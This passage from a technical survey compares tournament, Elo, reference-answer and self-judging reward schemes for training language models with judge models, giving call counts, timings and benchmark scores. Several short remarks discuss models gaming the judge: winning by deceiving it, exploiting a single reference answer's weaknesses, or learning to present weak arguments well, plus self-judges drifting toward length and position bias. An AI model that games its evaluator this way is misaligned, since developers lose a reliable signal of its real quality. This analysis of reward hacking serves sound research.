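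The first knockout took 48 hours longer than pointwise scoring, and the number of calls cannot explain the difference. Three of the five pointwise methods score five to seven criteria separately, which takes 40 to 56 calls per prompt, yet the average time for all five was 11.5 hours. Longer judge prompts probably account for some of the difference. Models trained with tournaments may also have written longer reports or searched more, which would slow down every step regardless of the judge.

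Another delay arises when the model writes new answers while still training on earlier ones. A round-robin cannot finish until the slowest answer has arrived and been judged in all its matches. By then the model has changed, so the rewards apply to answers from an outdated version. Zhou and colleagues reduce this delay by matching each answer, as soon as it is ready, with the best, median and worst of those already finished, so that judging overlaps with writing.

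### Why the Swiss result differs from the simulations

The Swiss system was the most accurate format for its number of matches in simulations by Sziklai and colleagues, but it finished fourth of five in training. The experiments compared different things, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

In the simulations, a Swiss tournament ranked a field better than a plain knockout with the same number of matches, but Zhang and colleagues did not train a model with a plain knockout. Training with their Swiss tournament gave a lower score than training with a seeded knockout, double elimination or a round-robin, all of which used more matches. The round-robin's lead would be expected from the simulations. The Swiss tournament scored 1.9 points below double elimination, which also started from a random draw but used two more matches.

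The seeded knockout's result is harder to explain, since realistic seeding helped little in the simulations. But in the training experiment, the judge's scores also broke ties in the knockout. The Swiss ranking used only wins and opponents' wins, although the judge scored both answers in every Swiss match too. The experiment therefore compared a knockout that used the scores with a Swiss system that did not.

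Using the margin of victory might narrow that difference. Csató and Sziklai simulated team chess and ranked teams either by matches won or by points from the individual games, which reflect how clearly a team won. When the title was equally likely to still be open in the last round, game points ranked teams more accurately. This is only indirect support, because the study looked at accuracy and suspense together. A Swiss tournament of candidate answers could test the idea by breaking ties with the judge's scores, which requires no extra calls.

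The Swiss system's advantage also depends on field size. With 32 players, a five-round Swiss tournament did clearly better than a knockout. With eight players and no upsets, as shown earlier, it did only slightly better than a knockout with as many matches, and slightly worse than double elimination. Even the sports results therefore give little reason to expect the Swiss system to do best at the size used in training.

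The Swiss system can be useful with language-model judges even when the field is small. *PsychePass* (2026) ranked language models by their skill as therapists and found that four Swiss rounds gave nearly the same order as a full round-robin at about half the cost. If that means half the matches, the field had about eight to ten models. However, the skills of those models probably varied more than the quality of eight answers from a single model would, and the tournament had four rounds instead of three.

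Zhang and colleagues converted the final places into the same evenly spaced rewards under every format, so training on groups where the judge was guessing could have been too strong under the round-robin as well as Swiss. The explanation suggested earlier, that Swiss win counts are equally spread out whether the judge is consistent or guessing, therefore does not apply to this experiment.

The remaining explanation is chance, which probably accounts for much of the Swiss system's disadvantage. The whole disadvantage comes from Search requests, where two runs of the seeded knockout differed from each other by almost as much. On the other types of request, the Swiss system was level with the round-robin. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against using the Swiss system for training, but no training experiment supports using it either.

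Settling the matter by training alone would take a lot of computation. To detect a true gap of 4.2 points four times out of five, a developer would need at least four runs per format if the standard deviation between runs is 2 points, and about fifteen if it is 4 points. Testing the rankings directly would take much less computation and no training runs. The developer could have the judge compare every pair in 300 groups of eight, in both orders, which takes 16,800 calls. Replaying each format on the stored verdicts would show how closely its ranking matches the round-robin ranking at any number of matches, with and without seeding or scores. The developer could repeat the random draws thousands of times with almost no extra computation.

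## Training experiments with reference answers and fitted ratings

The tournament formats compared above produced similarly good models, but they all used many judge calls. Several newer methods are designed to rank a group of answers with fewer calls. Some give each answer a few opponents and estimate its strength from the results. Others compare new answers with reference answers written earlier.

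### Elo ratings from random opponents

*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) introduced a judge that reasons at length before it picks the better of two answers. For larger groups, it uses a knockout tournament to find the best answer, or Elo ratings when every answer needs a reward.

In the training experiment, a seven-billion-parameter model wrote eight answers to each question, and each answer was matched against four randomly chosen opponents. Elo ratings from these matches served as rewards. The model's scores on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, another test of knowledge and reasoning, rose steadily, although training used no reference answers. *Reward Reasoning Model* does not report a comparable run with win rates or pointwise scores, so the experiment shows that Elo rewards can work, but not that they work better than simpler ones.

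Choosing opponents at random saved no judge calls. Eight answers with four opponents each make 32 matches, four more than a round-robin. The same pair can be drawn twice, so the 32 matches cover only about 23 of the 28 pairs on average. A round-robin would have covered every pair, and its win counts would have ranked the answers without a rating system.

A separate test compared Elo ratings with a knockout tournament for picking one of eight answers to each mathematics problem. Elo picked a correct answer 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points more often, with both sizes of judge and with or without repeated votes. The knockout therefore chose a winner almost as well with only seven matches. The test did not measure how well either method ranked the other seven answers.

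### Opponents from a live leaderboard

*Reasoning Arena*, by Zhou and colleagues at the University of Cambridge and Mistral AI, uses tournaments on problems where a program can check the final answer. If all eight answers to a problem are right, or all are wrong, the program gives them equal rewards and every advantage is zero. Developers usually discard such uniform groups and have the model write more answers. Here, the program still sets the rewards for mixed groups, but a judge ranks the answers in uniform groups by the quality of their reasoning. Uniform groups made up 43% to 45% of all groups.

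Each new answer is compared only with the current best, median and worst answers in its group, ranked by win rate. In a group of eight, the first answer has no opponent, the second has one, the third has two and the other five have three each, which makes 18 matches instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair. A group of sixteen needs 42 matches instead of 120. A penalised Bradley-Terry fit then corrects for the differences between opponents.

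Comparisons with three opponents can place a late answer only roughly, as above the best, below the worst, or on one side of the median. Two late answers with the same results against the same opponents receive the same strength unless a later answer is compared with one of the two.

Zhou and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Mistral model and averaged its scores over four mathematics competitions, GPQA and a coding benchmark.

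| Reward | Judge calls per judged group | Answers written per step | Time per step, relative to the checker alone | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker alone | 0 | 908 | 1.00 | 46.3 |
| Round-robin for every group | 28 | 465 | 0.59 | 51.6 |
| Pointwise marks for uniform groups | 8 | 660 | 0.60 | 51.3 |
| Round-robin for uniform groups | 28 | 459 | 0.59 | 53.5 |
| Live opponents for uniform groups | 18 | 455 | 0.73 | 53.9 |

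The live version beat the checker alone by 7.6 points. Both versions of *Reasoning Arena* also trained faster, mainly because the model wrote half as many answers now that it didn't have to replace discarded groups. But both versions needed extra hardware for the judge, which had 685 billion parameters.

The published speed-up was 41% with the round-robin but only 27% with live opponents, even though the live version was designed to reduce delays. The model trained with live opponents wrote longer reasoning, which slows every step. Zhou and colleagues also gave the judge enough hardware to prevent queues, and a round-robin loses little time when there are no queues.

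The two versions' scores are too close to show which is better, and the ten missing matches did no visible harm. The round-robin led by about 3 points on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, and the live version led by 4.4 points on the 2026 edition. The runs also used different rewards, win rates for the round-robin and fitted strengths for the live version, so they don't isolate the effect of the opponents.

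The round-robin's lead of 2.2 points over pointwise marks may be partly due to the pointwise judge's coarse scale, which had only three marks: fully correct, minor errors or wrong. In a group of eight wrong answers, most presumably got the lowest mark, so the group still added little to training.

Standardisation gives these uniform groups as much weight as mixed ones. Training therefore makes some right answers less likely because their reasoning has gaps, and some wrong answers more likely because their reasoning looks better. In one published example, where the correct answer was 27, the judge ranked an answer of 20 above an unsupported guess of 41. The answer of 20 assumed a false pattern, but the judge credited it for attempting to reason and for being closer to 27. The higher benchmark scores suggest that such verdicts help on balance, but rewarding them could also teach a model to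 present weak arguments well.

### Fixed reference answers

Live opponents come from the same group, so each prompt needs a new leaderboard. Wang and colleagues also tested reference answers that a fixed model had written before training. An answer's reward was the number of reference answers it beat. They compared this method with a round-robin inside the group and with a simpler method. In the simpler method, the judge compared each answer with one reference answer, and the judge's confidence was the reward.

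The table shows results for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model that reasoned before answering and was trained with a judge of the same size. The call counts follow from the number of matches and votes.

| Reward | Judge calls per group | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench | MATH-500 | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence against one reference | 8 | 35.8 | 48.3 | 41.2 | 10.5 |
| Round-robin | 28 | 38.7 | 56.6 | 46.4 | 13.2 |
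| Round-robin, 8 votes per match and cycle repair | 224 | 40.0 | 57.8 | 47.4 | 15.2 |
| Eight references | 64 | 39.4 | 58.1 | 47.8 | 10.6 |
| Eight references, 8 votes per match | 512 | 41.3 | 59.8 | 48.6 | 11.8 |

Wang and colleagues present reference answers as requiring less computation than a round-robin, but in this experiment they took more than twice as many calls. The paper correctly counts m(m − 1)/2 matches in a round-robin of m answers, but wrongly describes this as growing like m log m rather than m². Using n reference answers takes m × n matches, which is fewer than a round-robin only if n is below (m − 1)/2. The limit is therefore three reference answers for a group of eight and seven for a group of sixteen.

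Eight votes per match multiplied the judge calls by eight but added only 1.2 to 2 hours of training. The judge ran on eight GPUs in parallel with training, so most of its work may not have lengthened the run. Matches against stored answers can also start as soon as one new answer is ready.

Without extra votes, reference answers beat the round-robin in 16 of 20 comparisons across two judges, two ways of answering and five benchmarks. The average lead was 0.8 points. Wang and colleagues attribute this lead to the stability of a fixed standard, but the additional verdicts could explain it just as well.

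The evidence for using several opponents is stronger. In a test with a smaller judge, Wang and colleagues gave the single-reference method as many judge calls as the ranking methods and used them for repeated votes. It reached 32.8 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 36.4 for the round-robin and 35.8 for several references. In sports simulations, too, new opponents were worth more than rematches.

Cycle repair had a smaller effect. Leaving it out of the round-robin lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 0.6 points with the smaller judge and 1.9 with the larger. It lowered the score on MMLU-Redux, a knowledge test, by 1.3 and 1.5 points. All four scores were better with the repair, but each difference is small enough to be chance.

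*Tournament Style RL* uses a similar reward, the share of matches an answer wins against a small set of ranked reference answers of varying quality. The method outperformed existing ones across four subjective tasks and two models, and people who compared the outputs blind also preferred its outputs.

*RankBuffer* repeated the reference method of Wang and colleagues, and the trained model averaged 51.6, below pointwise GRPO and all four tournament methods. The method also used about 219,000 judge calls, the most in the comparison.

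The most likely reason is the choice of reference answers. Wang and colleagues took theirs from a reference version of the model, so early in training the new answers should have won about half their matches. *RankBuffer* used seven answers per prompt from Nectar, a public dataset of ranked responses from other models. If a trained model beats nearly all of these answers, its own answers receive nearly equal rewards.

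### A stored scale that grows

*RankBuffer*'s own method keeps an ordered scale of old answers for each prompt and updates it during training. The scale starts with four answers from either Nectar or the model's first group. The method ranks each new group in two steps.

1. For each new answer, the judge reads the whole scale in order and chooses the gap where the answer belongs. Four stored answers leave five gaps, counting the two ends. All eight calls can run at once.
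2. If several new answers land in the same gap, one more call ranks them against each other.

Answers receive evenly spaced rewards according to the resulting order, and the scale of stored answers is then updated. A new answer that ranks beyond either end extends the scale, at most once per end in each pass through the data. If three or more new answers fall between the same two adjacent stored answers, the middle one is added. A stored answer between the ends is removed after three passes in which no new answer lands next to it.

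Training used 36,900 judge calls, or about nine per group, which is close to the eight that pointwise scoring needs. The four tournament methods each used between 84,000 and 104,000 calls in the same setup. The reduction in tokens is smaller because each placement call contains all the stored answers. The judge processed 89 million tokens, more than three times as many as for pointwise GRPO and over half as many as for the tournament method that used the fewest.

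Without the second step, new answers in the same gap shared a rank, and the average score fell from 57.3 to 54.3. The step took only about 1.5 calls to the judge per group. Training averaged seven gaps, and eight answers scattered over them at random would need about 2.2 calls, so the new answers evidently cluster in a few gaps. The judge also has to rank several answers at once in this step, although in earlier tests a third answer could change how a judge ordered two others.

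The judge needs the text of the stored answers as well as their order. When it was given only their labels, the AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 82.8 to 51.9.

Other design choices had no clear effect. When the scale started from Nectar, four stored answers did better than two or seven. When it started from the model's own answers, seven did best and four did worst. Letting a language model choose which answers to keep gave 56.6, and also showing it the next group of answers lowered this to 55.0.

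Ten versions of the method kept both ranking steps and showed the judge the stored answers. Their scores averaged 56.1, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The main version scored 1.2 points above that average, but the best of ten equally good versions would lead by about 1.3 points through luck. The four tournament methods averaged 57.1. A cautious estimate is therefore that the stored scale lowers the score by about one point and requires over 60% fewer judge calls.

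The method also depends on repeating prompts, because it reuses a prompt's stored answers only when that prompt comes up again. In this experiment, the model trained on each of 1,000 prompts four times.

### How reference answers age

A fixed opponent becomes less useful as the model improves. An opponent that the model beats 95% of the time provides about a fifth as much information per match as an evenly matched one, by the formula given earlier.

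Standardisation makes the problem worse. Suppose eight new answers each play eight reference answers and win every match with probability 0.99. In about 53% of groups, the new answers win all 64 matches, so every advantage is zero. In another 34%, they lose exactly one match. The answer that lost receives an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven receive +0.38, although one stray verdict may be the only difference between them.

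In *RankBuffer*, the original Nectar answers moved towards the bottom of the scale as better answers were added. New answers that had extended the scale upwards made up 71% of the stored answers in its top tenth after the first pass and 82% after the fourth. To test whether updates mattered, *RankBuffer* froze some scales after the first pass.

| Source of the first stored answers | Updated throughout | Frozen after the first pass |
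|---|---|---|
| Nectar | 57.3 | 55.0 |
| The model's own answers | 55.3 | 56.5 |

Updating helped the scale that began with Nectar and hurt the one that began with the model's own answers. Those answers may have been similar enough to the model's later ones to stay useful for four passes, but both differences could also be due to chance. A longer run would better test whether reference answers become less useful as the model trains.

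Reference answers can stay current if the model writes a new one at each step, as in the reference-only run by Zhang and colleagues. But then, as with tournaments, the average reward can't show whether the model is improving.

When *RankBuffer* updates its scale, it stores the highest-ranked answer that goes beyond the top and never removes the answer at the top. An answer that got there by luck or by deceiving the judge can therefore stay at the top until the judge ranks another above it. The damage is limited because answers that crowd below it still go through the second ranking step.

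### Learning to beat one opponent

A model trained against one reference answer may learn to exploit that answer's weaknesses. In the cycle from the eight-answer example, if C is the only reference answer, B earns a win and D a loss, so training favours B over D even though the judge prefers D to B. If B is the reference answer instead, D wins and C loses. A round-robin would give all three the same reward.

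Using several reference answers reduces the dependence on any one of them, provided that they differ. Eight answers from one model may share the same omission or the same plain style, and a new answer that avoids it would beat all eight without being better in other ways. The set in *Tournament Style RL* covers a range of quality, so some of its answers should remain hard to beat for longer as the model improves, but they may still be similar in style.

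### Models that judge their own answers

The judge can also fall behind an improving model. In *URPO*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that a fixed judge limits how far a model can improve. One response is to train the same model to both write and judge.

In *SERL*, Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B write four answers to each prompt and compare every pair four times, twice in each order, for a total of 24 judgements per prompt. Each answer's reward is based on its share of wins. Each judgement also earns a reward: +1 if the winner's overall win rate is higher than the loser's, −1 if lower, and 0 if equal.

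Within 48 training steps, the model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 52.4% to 59.9%, close to the 62.2% of Qwen3-32B, which is four times as large. Without the reward for judging, the model reached only 54.5%.

That reward measures consistency, not accuracy. In the eight-answer example, with one verdict per pair, the judge wrongly prefers G to F. G also has more wins than F, so the mistake would receive +1. A judge that always chose the longer answer would be perfectly consistent.

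Ou and colleagues found that such biases grew when training did not control for them. Without swapping positions, the judge came to favour the second answer, and the win rate was 54.0%. Without length control, summaries grew to more than 1,000 tokens within a few steps, compared with around 600 when it was used. The length control counts a match only if the two answers' lengths are within about 20% of each other, and it gives shorter winners more credit. A side effect of the formula as written is that an answer much longer or shorter than all the others can't earn any wins, however good it is.

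Lu and colleagues give the judge an outside standard by also training their model to rank answers that people or other models have already ranked. The reward for this task is Kendall's tau between the model's ranking and the given one. During training, the model scores all eight of its answers to a prompt in a single call, whereas any tournament needs many more calls. The trained model scored 85.2 on RewardBench, a test of judges, compared with 83.6 for a judge trained separately. That is encouraging, but in the experiments on deceptive answers described earlier, a judge's accuracy on a fixed test set poorly predicted how well it held up in training.
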